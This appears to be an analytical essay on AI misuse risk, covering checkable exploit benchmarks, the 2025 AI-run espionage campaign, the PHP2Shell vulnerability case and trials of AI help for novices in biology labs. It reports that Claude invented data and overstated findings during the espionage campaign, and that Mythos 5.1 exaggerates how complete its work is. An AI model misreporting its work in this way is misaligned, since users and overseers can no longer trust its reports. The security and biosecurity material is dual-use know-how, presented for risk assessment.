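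Switching models to get new answers, rather than to check old ones, also has a limit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems. That is more than twice the share that correlations between pairs of models would suggest, though the estimate rests on just 17 problems. At least one model was right on each of the other problems, so someone with an answer key could have found correct answers to about 95% of them. Chen found that without an answer key, combining models rarely beats using the best single model.

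A second model can reasonably be used to catch slips, but its answer is a poor test of whether a plan will work. It is least reliable on the questions that models in general get wrong, and a novice can't tell which questions those are.

### The verifier's law

Developers also repeat attempts, on a far larger scale, when they train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In July 2025, Wei proposed the verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. Such training works best when everyone agrees on what makes a good answer and when checks take seconds, can be run many at a time and have little noise. It also helps if the check can rank answers instead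 of only passing or failing them.

This kind of training can make up for a check that the user lacks. If a developer trains a model on thousands of spreadsheet problems with known answers, *p* rises for every treasurer, including those who can't test a formula. Developers can also make a task easier to check by preparing aids in advance, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Similarly, a treasurer without the sheet could spend an evening working out the fees by hand and then test each formula in seconds.

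If Wei is right, models will improve fastest at the harmful tasks that are easy to check, where misusers already gain the most from repeated attempts. This can happen even if nobody trains a model to do harm. For example, finding faults in one's own software is legitimate work with quick checks, and it takes the same skill as finding them in someone else's. Progress should be slower where feedback is slow, as it is with apple trees.

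The law is a rule of thumb, though. Wei gives no way to measure how checkable a task is, and his main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he notes that a benchmark without a quick, objective check would have trouble becoming popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of the progress was due to the checks.

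The quality of the check also matters in training. Rao and colleagues trained a small Llama model on solutions that an automatic check had accepted. Picking from sixteen attempts per problem gave three times as many training examples as picking from two, yet the resulting model scored slightly lower on mathematics tests (20.7% against 21.7%). They attribute this to solutions with correct final answers but faulty reasoning.

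Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Wei's law. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, leading AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. One such test can't show that the agents failed because the work was hard to verify, since research papers are also long and have to be original. But the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was original too, and a computer could check every step of that proof, which is some evidence for the law.

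Models can keep improving at open-ended tasks even as the gap grows. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, and they plan to repeat their test with newer models. To be useful for a harmful task that is hard to check, AI only has to be right often enough that acting on its first answer is worth the risk, even if it remains worse at that task than at mathematics.

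## Software exploits, which can be tested by running them

Of the harmful uses of AI, software exploits are most like the padlock code. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner didn't intend. An exploit is an input or small program that takes advantage of the flaw, and anyone with a candidate exploit can test it by running it.

### Why a working exploit proves itself

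A user who suspects that a calendar program will wrongly print February 29, 2100 can test that date on her own computer. She doesn't need an expert, and the company that sells the program never learns that she tried.

Exploits for widely used software allow the same kind of test, because people can download most browsers and web servers and run them in private. They can run the software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and quickly reset it after a failed attempt. They can also run several virtual machines side by side. Setting up the right version of the program takes some skill, but telling whether the exploit worked takes very little. The only outsider that might notice the testing is the company whose model wrote the exploit.

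The simplest sign of success is a crash, which shows that the program did something its programmers didn't plan, though many crashes are of no use to an attacker. A stricter test puts a random 20-digit number in a file that the program should never reveal. If the exploit prints the number, it has gained access, since a lucky guess has one chance in 10²⁰. Almost no wrong answers pass this test, so the ceiling that the treasurer faced because of her unreliable check is close to 100% here. Further attempts keep helping as long as the model has some chance of success.

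### How benchmarks grade exploits

Researchers can use the same tests to grade AI models thousands of times without human judges. Anthropic publishes such results in its system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, and its safeguards pass flagged security requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore says that Fable 5 performs nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on these tasks, and it reports scores only for Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The September card treats Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 the same way.

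In CyberGym, a model gets a general description of a known flaw in an open-source program and must produce an input that triggers it. Mythos 5 succeeded on its first attempt in 83.8% of 1,507 tasks, and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. Mythos 5 also caused at least one crash in 99.4% of the tasks, so in nearly one task in six it crashed the program without reproducing the described flaw. Those cases count as failures on the benchmark, even though someone who wanted any crash could use them. By September Anthropic had dropped CyberGym because the scores were too close to the maximum to be informative.

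Anthropic built a harder test from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. It gives the model a fully patched program and no hint of where a flaw might be. Mythos 5 caused at least a memory-related crash in 80.0% of about 830 targets, but it took full control of only 13. Mythos 5.1 crashed slightly fewer targets (78.7%) and took full control of 17.

In the Firefox 147 test, which Anthropic developed with the browser's maker, Mozilla, a model has to turn crashes that an older model found into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of its 250 trials, while Opus 4.8 managed 8.8%. Three months later, Anthropic reported 98.0% for Mythos 5.1, also over 250 trials, and 52.4% for Claude Opus 5. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which confines damage, and other layers of protection, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over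 a complete Firefox. Mozilla fixed the flaws in version 148.

Single-attempt scores understate the risk from weaker models when exploits can be checked this reliably. If each attempt by Opus 4.8 had an independent 8.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 60% in ten attempts and 90% in twenty-five. The real figures are probably lower, because some crashes are much harder to exploit than others, and retrying those helps little. But an attacker doesn't need to exploit all fifty groups of crashes and can move on to an easier one.

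ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It divides the path from a first crash to full control into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one. The checks are repeated with a different memory layout, so a value that worked once by luck doesn't count. Mythos 5.1 reached full control in 222 of 410 runs. In half the runs, the testing software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early, which raised its average from 11.80 capabilities to 12.61.

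ExploitBench gives the model each flawed program along with the fix for the flaw. The scores therefore measure how well the model can work backward from a published fix to an attack, which anyone could try with a security update that some users have not yet installed.

*ExploitGym* (2026) introduced a larger benchmark of 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The version in Anthropic's September card has 869. Each task supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and the model must use it to read a secret that changes with each run. Reading the secret proves that the model broke in, but not that it used the intended flaw, so an AI judge checks that separately. In Anthropic's runs, the judge was the same model that had written the exploit, which makes this part of the grading less trustworthy. A misuser wouldn't need the judge, because any flaw that gave access would be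 enough.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, described flaw reproduced | 78.1% | 83.8% | not run |
| OSS-Fuzz, crash or worse | 61.5% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets under full control | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| ExploitBench, average out of 16, with reminders to keep trying | 5.56 | 10.75 | 12.61 |
| Firefox 147, working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

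Nearly all the change is in the last three rows. Opus 4.8 could already find crashes, but the newer models are better at turning a crash into control of the program, a long task in which each stage clearly succeeds or fails. This fits Wei's rule that AI improves fastest where answers can be checked quickly, although general progress in programming could have produced the same pattern.

### Where testing is expensive

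Suppose a library's website is meant to let members renew a book unless someone else has reserved it, but the programmer forgets to check for reservations. Every page still loads normally, and the only sign of trouble is a reader who waits months for the book she reserved. To notice the flaw, a tester has to know what the site was supposed to do.

Flaws in a program's logic often don't cause crashes, and the benchmarks contain few of them. Many of ExploitGym's tasks, for instance, come from projects that feed programs unusual inputs and record what crashes. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that models can find logic flaws. Once someone suspects a logic flaw, though, checking for it may be easy. For example, a library member who suspects that the website will renew a book someone else has reserved can press "renew" and see whether the due date changes.

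Live systems are a bigger obstacle to testing. An attacker's private copy may differ from the target in its version, settings or surrounding custom code, so an exploit that worked on the copy can fail on the target. A failed attempt may crash the service or leave a log entry, and the attacker can't reset someone else's server, so they may get only a few tries.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on practice networks, and Anthropic included the results for Mythos 5 in its June card. In a simulated company network with weak security, the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. No model had completed the attack on a similar network with some basic defenses, such as antivirus software on every machine, though the best attempts got to step 21 of 23. The software recorded suspicious activity, but neither network had defenders who acted on it, so the results don't show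 how often a failed step would have ended a real attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of an AI system attacking live targets. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

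The group spent much less time checking Claude's work than Claude spent doing it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and testing an exploit for it, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving its use. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on the review.

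Even so, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported login credentials that didn't work and "critical discoveries" that turned out to be public information. The attackers had to validate every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

These mistakes are fairly easy to catch. Trying a password shows whether it works, and a web search can show that a secret is already public. But testing a password on a live system means trying to log in, and administrators look for failed logins. Newer models still make errors of this kind. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 card that Mythos 5.1, in the company's own research, often states easy-to-check guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is.

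Outside experts doubted parts of the account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other security teams look for the attackers or confirm the story. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic also had to correct its public announcement, which first gave a rate of thousands of requests per second. The corrected text, like the full report, describes thousands of requests made at several per second.

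The correction matters for judging how much the AI did. At three requests per second, 5,000 requests take less than half an hour. No person types that fast, so the attack must have been automated, but the pace doesn't show that an AI ran it, because ordinary scanning programs have sent requests faster than that for decades. The 80 to 90% estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own records of what Claude did, which outsiders can't inspect.

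The attackers also had less privacy than someone running a downloaded model at home, because Anthropic saw their requests and eventually detected them from their sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned their accounts and warned the affected organizations. A company that supplies a model may therefore see misuse even when the attacker tests exploits in private.

### What a defender has to check

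One failing date is enough to prove that the calendar program has a flaw, but a repair has to work for every date without breaking anything else. Suppose the program's maker hears about February 29, 2100 and adds an exception for that year. The program will still print February 29, 2200. If the maker then puts in the proper rule for century years, a payroll program that stored its dates as day counts from the old calendar will be a day off for everything after February 2100.

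A defender can quickly test part of a repair by rerunning the original exploit, which takes seconds, and then running the program's ordinary tests. DARPA, the US military's research agency, relied on such checks in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted (54 flaws) and correctly patched 68% (43 flaws). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Repairing about four of every five planted flaws they found is a good result, but a patch that passes the organizers' tests can still fail on an input that nobody tried.

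Repair looks harder in a benchmark from Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools. Models must fix flaws in real code without breaking what the code does. In June 2026, Endor Labs reported that Fable 5 kept the code working in 59.8% of tasks but passed the security tests in only 19.0%. By September, its successor had raised those rates to 87.2% and 37.4%, the best result on the company's leaderboard (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

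The gap between that 37.4% and the 98.0% for Firefox exploits doesn't establish that attack is far ahead of defense, because the two tests use different software and different tasks, and the Firefox score comes from a model without safeguards. Fable 5.1's safeguards may also have routed some of the repair tasks to a weaker model. The comparison within the repair benchmark is more informative. Fable 5.1 wrote working code more than twice as often as secure code. Ordinary tests reveal broken features quickly, but a remaining security hole causes no trouble until someone looks for it.

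### Bug reports that nobody tested

Exploits are easy to test, but this helps defenders only if somebody tests them. Maintainers of open-source software rely on strangers to report flaws, and AI models can write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

The developers of curl, a free program that many other programs use to transfer data, were among the first to complain about AI-generated security reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability, and that about a fifth looked like AI-generated junk. But that September he praised a long list of suspected bugs that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI, which led to dozens of fixes. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove the incentive to send in bad ones.

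The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used on the servers of about 70% of websites, have had a similar experience. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counted 15 confirmed vulnerabilities published between July 1 and mid-October. In the same period, the team closed 106 reports that didn't describe a vulnerability, repeated an earlier report or couldn't be reproduced. A false crash report takes the sender a minute to produce, but ruling it out takes a volunteer as long as confirming a real one, which may be an afternoon.

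The team responds by asking senders for something it can run. It handles reports fastest when they include the shortest script that triggers the problem, along with the exact version and settings. This makes the sender responsible for testing the exploit, which they can do easily, and lets the maintainers quickly check it themselves. A script is less useful for judging how serious a flaw is, which depends on what an attacker could gain from it. Daubois writes that senders gloss over the impact more often than anything else. The team uses an OpenAI model to help follow an exploit through the code and to group reports with a common cause, but a person still decides every case.

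### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP also illustrates the difference between proving that a flaw exists and proving that a repair works. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the case back to 2024, when a developer fixing another problem noticed signs of a fault in how PHP handles memory. People suspected that an attacker could exploit it, but nobody knew how. Each proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or forcing changes to many extensions maintained by others. Without a working attack to settle the argument, work on the repair stalled and restarted for months.

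On August 11, 2026, twelve days into an audit, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. Fixing the fault became the PHP Foundation's top security priority that same day. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) says that Calif had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used only generally available models, without special tools. The firm thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model.

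The repair took ten weeks. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that it changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. The foundation had planned a coordinated release, but details leaked on October 20, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own exploit. PHP released the fixes the next day. By then, European and British authorities had advised organizations to take affected systems offline.

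Security specialists had already seen the first exploitation attempts on October 17, four days before the patches, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Large-scale attempts began soon after the release. Attackers can learn from a published fix where to look for the flaw, and models that do well on ExploitBench are good at this kind of work. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

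The disaster that many people feared didn't come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, concluded at the end of October that website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the profession had overreacted. That is hard to test, because a quiet month would be expected whether the emergency measures worked or the danger was smaller than it seemed.

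On November 19, PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which resulted from an incomplete fix for the October flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw, reported four days later, reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Specialists had worked for ten weeks with AI tools and outside auditors, but they had not covered every case. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity’s new AI paradox*, argues that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them, and in this case he is right.

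Hurried repairs are also risky because, as with the payroll program, a correct fix can break something that depended on the old behavior. According to the PHP Foundation, the security team had taken so long to choose a fix partly because it feared shipping the wrong one.

### When cheap testing favors the defender

Attackers and defenders can run the same tests, so a cheaper test doesn't obviously favor either. A small calculation shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose a program has *n* flaws, a defender finds and repairs each one beforehand with chance *d*, and an attacker finds each one with chance *a*. If all these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw with chance

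$$1-\bigl(1-a(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If software has 100 flaws and an attacker finds 5% of them, the attacker is almost certain to succeed when the defender repairs none. Repairing 90% of the flaws still leaves the attacker a 39% chance of success, and repairing 99% lowers it to 5%. Most of the benefit therefore comes only when the defender has repaired nearly all the flaws. If better models then raise the share of flaws the attacker finds from 5% to 20%, the chance of success rises to 18%.

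The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. Different AI models tend to go wrong on the same questions, as the research on shared errors found, and they may also find and miss the same flaws. The PHP case fits this, since Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported it less than two weeks later. When attackers and defenders use similar models, a defender who searches first removes many of the flaws that the attackers would have found. But a flaw that three groups can find within two weeks will not stay secret for long, so the defender has to repair it quickly.

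Defenders have some advantages in that race. They can test their own systems openly, with the source code and as many failed attempts as they like, while an attacker on a live network risks being exposed by the logs. They can also search a program for flaws before they release it, when no attacker has a copy. OpenAI, which funded Calif's audit, calls this head start a "Defender's Window". The advantage is largest for a company that runs its own software and can update every machine in an afternoon. It is much smaller for a project like PHP, whose users install updates on their own schedule, if at all. Attackers can use the published fix against those users until every server is updated.

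Defenders can sometimes rule out whole classes of flaws instead of searching for them one by one. In some programming languages, the compiler, which prepares a program to run, rejects code that could contain certain kinds of memory errors. Both of the October PHP flaws were memory errors. Rewriting old software in such a language is slow and can introduce new mistakes, but the compiler then checks for these memory errors every time the code changes, so defenders don't have to keep searching for them.

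A machine-checked proof can show defenders that no input can break a program, which testing can't do. Such a proof is hard to write, but a computer can check it reliably. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers published a proof in 2009 that its code does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of C code.

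Proving software secure took so much work that it was done only for small, critical programs, but AI is reducing that work. Models now write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and proofs about programs use similar tools. These proofs suit AI well because the checker rejects a wrong one at once and the model can try again. Defenders trying to show that a program has no exploitable flaw therefore benefit from quick retries, which usually help attackers.

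A proof covers only what its specification covers, though. If the library forgets to write down the rule about reserved books, its website can be proved correct and still let members renew reserved books. The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. For PHP, somebody would have to specify what older programs and third-party extensions are allowed to rely on, and the repair stalled partly because people disagreed over how much of that to break.

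## Laboratory biology, where a novice cannot judge the advice

An attacker with a candidate exploit learns within seconds whether it works, but a person who follows a model's advice in a biology laboratory may wait days or weeks for a result. A bad result rarely shows which piece of advice was wrong, or whether any of it was.

Home bakers face a harmless version of this problem. A man who has never baked bread asks a model how to make a sourdough starter, the living mix of flour and water that makes the dough rise. On the fourth day the jar smells sharp, and he doesn't know whether that is a good sign. A week later his loaf comes out flat, and he can't tell whether the instructions were wrong, the kitchen was too cold, or he handled the dough badly. An experienced baker would have known from the smell on the fourth day whether to start again.

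### The paradox of uplift

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programs at George Mason University, argues that users who know too little about a field can't judge whether a model's guidance is accurate. The people who most need a model's help are therefore the least able to notice when it is bad. Users with enough expertise to notice often don't need the help.

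Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even perfect instructions would not give a novice the hands-on skill or the judgment to adapt a procedure to a different laboratory. Experts also have to test a model's advice at the bench before they can rely on it.

Someone with intermediate skill can get more out of an unreliable model than either a novice or an expert can. For example, a restaurant cook who has never baked bread couldn't write a recipe for it, but he would notice an absurd oven temperature.

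### Hands-on knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and struggle to put into words. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of scientists who say their cells look happy. They learned to see this by working with cells, and they can't explain to a beginner what to look for. Cells also react to conditions that scientists may not be measuring, such as humidity or the acidity of the water, so a procedure that works in one laboratory can fail in another.

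Much of this knowledge is skill at checking. An experienced scientist can see at a glance that her cells are unhealthy, while a novice with the same cells and the same instructions finds out only when the experiment fails.

Written instructions leave out much of what people need to know to produce a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet institute that designed a weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a second facility, which took five years to produce it. The staff there could not fill the gaps in the protocols until the designers came to work beside them, and then needed three more years of testing to adapt the process to the site. Former American weapons scientists told her that they took about two decades to feel they knew enough, even though their program recruited from leading universities.

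People who have such knowledge often don't realize it. In the Hear This Idea interview, she recalls a former Soviet weapons scientist who told her that terrorists could easily make a certain weapon. When she asked him to go through the stages one by one, at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind.

These were state programs that wanted large, dependable arsenals, so their timetables may not apply to someone with smaller aims. Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, think the barrier is lower than the history suggests. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure correctly takes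 weeks to months, as does learning to recognize common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the slowest skills on this scale are an obstacle for novices, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic ones. Many people have those basic skills; American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. But most of these graduates had teachers who pointed out their mistakes, and a misuser working in secret has no teacher to do this.

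Two of the skills on the scale are kinds of checking. After a few months of practice, a novice can often see that an experiment has gone wrong, but working out why may take years of experience. The skill that beginners learn first is therefore the less useful one, because it lets them know to try again but not what to change.

Other writers disagree about how much weight safety assessments should give to tacit knowledge. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* sides with the skeptics, arguing that researchers published protocols for most of the relevant techniques long ago and that finding instructions was never the hard part. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to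 build a bomb. His success shows that one determined person could do it, but not how many others tried and failed. Chemicals also behave more predictably than living cells.

### The Active Site trial

Historical cases can't show how much a chatbot helps a beginner, so researchers began testing beginners in laboratories. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, employees with no experience of laboratory work attempted a short, simple experiment. Some had an AI reasoning model, and a control group had only the internet. The organizers recorded who completed which parts and observed how participants interacted with the model, the equipment and one another. The pilot was more useful for learning how to run such studies than for measuring precisely how much the model helped.

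*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group with the internet and AI models, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups could work in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours every weekday.

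The organizers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The model group used the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help unfiltered models could give a novice.

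Together, the tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the success rates for each task, and the last row is the trial's main measure.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
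| Assembling DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the model group completed all three core tasks. The uplift ratio *U* was therefore 0.79, which taken literally means that the models made people less likely to succeed. But two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

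So few people finished that the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate effect. The organizers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If models doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. The main result is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

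To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. They added this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished. It therefore deserves less trust than a measure chosen in advance, though it draws on far more than nine successes.

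The models helped most with growing cells. The model group succeeded more often (68.8% against 55.3%), needed fewer attempts and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). Growing cells was the task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it without a model. The models' benefit on this task is evidence against the idea that text can't help with hands-on work.

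To assemble DNA, participants had to choose particular pieces of DNA and materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants who used models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those who used the internet, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.

Model users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones. Both model users and internet users named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show beginners what healthy cells and good technique look like, so they can compare their own work with it. Over the weeks, model users came to think the models were helping them less, while internet users grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

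The averages also don't show how much participants differed. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at producing it had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, the rates in the table imply that about four people across the two groups would have completed all three core tasks, but nine did. Though these numbers are small, they suggest that some novices were much more capable than others, and a misuser could be one of the capable ones.

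The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because the organizers limited it to eight weeks and barred participants from studying in the evenings. The models also became outdated quickly. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, notes in METR's essay that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running.

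### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came in. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

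Like the Soviet scientist, the virologists overestimated what people without their training could do. But they expected models to raise success by only a third, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, while the medians for all 77 forecasters imply that models would more than double it. The virologists were the worst at predicting how many novices would succeed, but they may have been the best at predicting how much a model would change that. With only 17 people, this could easily be chance.

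The results slightly lowered estimates of the danger. The forecasters had put the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose, at 0.3%. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, the median fell to 0.2%, though 30 didn't change their estimates. They said that a fivefold uplift in a future trial would raise their estimate to 0.7%, but they didn't expect such an uplift soon. They predicted that 7% of the model group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models.

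### Wrong advice or untrained hands

The forecasters made that prediction before researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at why the novices had failed. The novices may have received good advice but lacked the skill to carry it out, or may have carried out bad advice.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) examined the DNA task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, expecting models to be particularly useful there. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. A person who can read DNA sequences can check these choices without going into the lab.

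According to the original count, 56 of the 60 model users who requested any materials asked for the right ones. Since only 12 of them succeeded, the obstacle seemed to be laboratory skill. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so the researchers checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in the last attempt.

| Participants in the model group | Original count | Recount from notebooks |
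|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 56 (assumed) | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

Of the 77 people in the model group, 17 never requested materials, 31 used a combination or method that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. The most common failure was in choosing a combination or method, which takes no manual skill.

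Requesting several pieces was a reasonable way to deal with doubt, much like asking a model for twenty padlock codes. But the cyclist can try twenty codes in twenty seconds, while these participants had to do another round of laboratory work for each combination they wanted to test. They did have an excellent check at the end, because they could submit finished DNA and learn within a day whether it matched the target. If it didn't match, they still had to work out whether the plan or the handling was at fault.

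The 41% probably overestimates what the others would have achieved with a better plan, because people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that success "could be as high as" this rate. If all 60 had had a workable plan and had succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the trial would have shown a large uplift on this task.

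Wrong advice is therefore a good explanation of why the models added so little here, but it doesn't explain why the internet group, which had no model, did about as badly. Novices in both groups had trouble finding the right plan, and the models of 2025 didn't solve that problem for many of those who had them. Hands-on skill was also a barrier, since more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. Skeptics who attributed the whole result to tacit knowledge were wrong about this task, but novices do need more than good advice.

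Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Both changes matter most to novices, who write vague questions and can't see what is wrong with the reply. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. However, their comparison concerns the quality of advice, and a better plan can still fail in the laboratory.

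### Biology tasks on a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices much more when the whole task was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several AI models and others with the internet alone. Nearly nine in ten of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

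The researchers, most of them at Scale AI and SecureBio, report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. On a test of practical virology questions, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts with internet access.

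These are large gains, but more than four out of five answers were still wrong overall. A high score relative to experts also partly reflects how hard the questions were. Anyone acting on the answers would have needed a way to find the right ones, and the participants' own judgment was a poor guide. When they were completely sure of an answer, they scored about 45%.

On many of the tests, the models did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while assisted novices scored 25%. The synergy ratio *S*, the joint result divided by the better solo result, was about 0.5. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about laboratory research, *S* was 0.7. Assisted novices beat the best model by 28% to 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. But a few participants had found the questions from that test and from LAB-Bench online,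 so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

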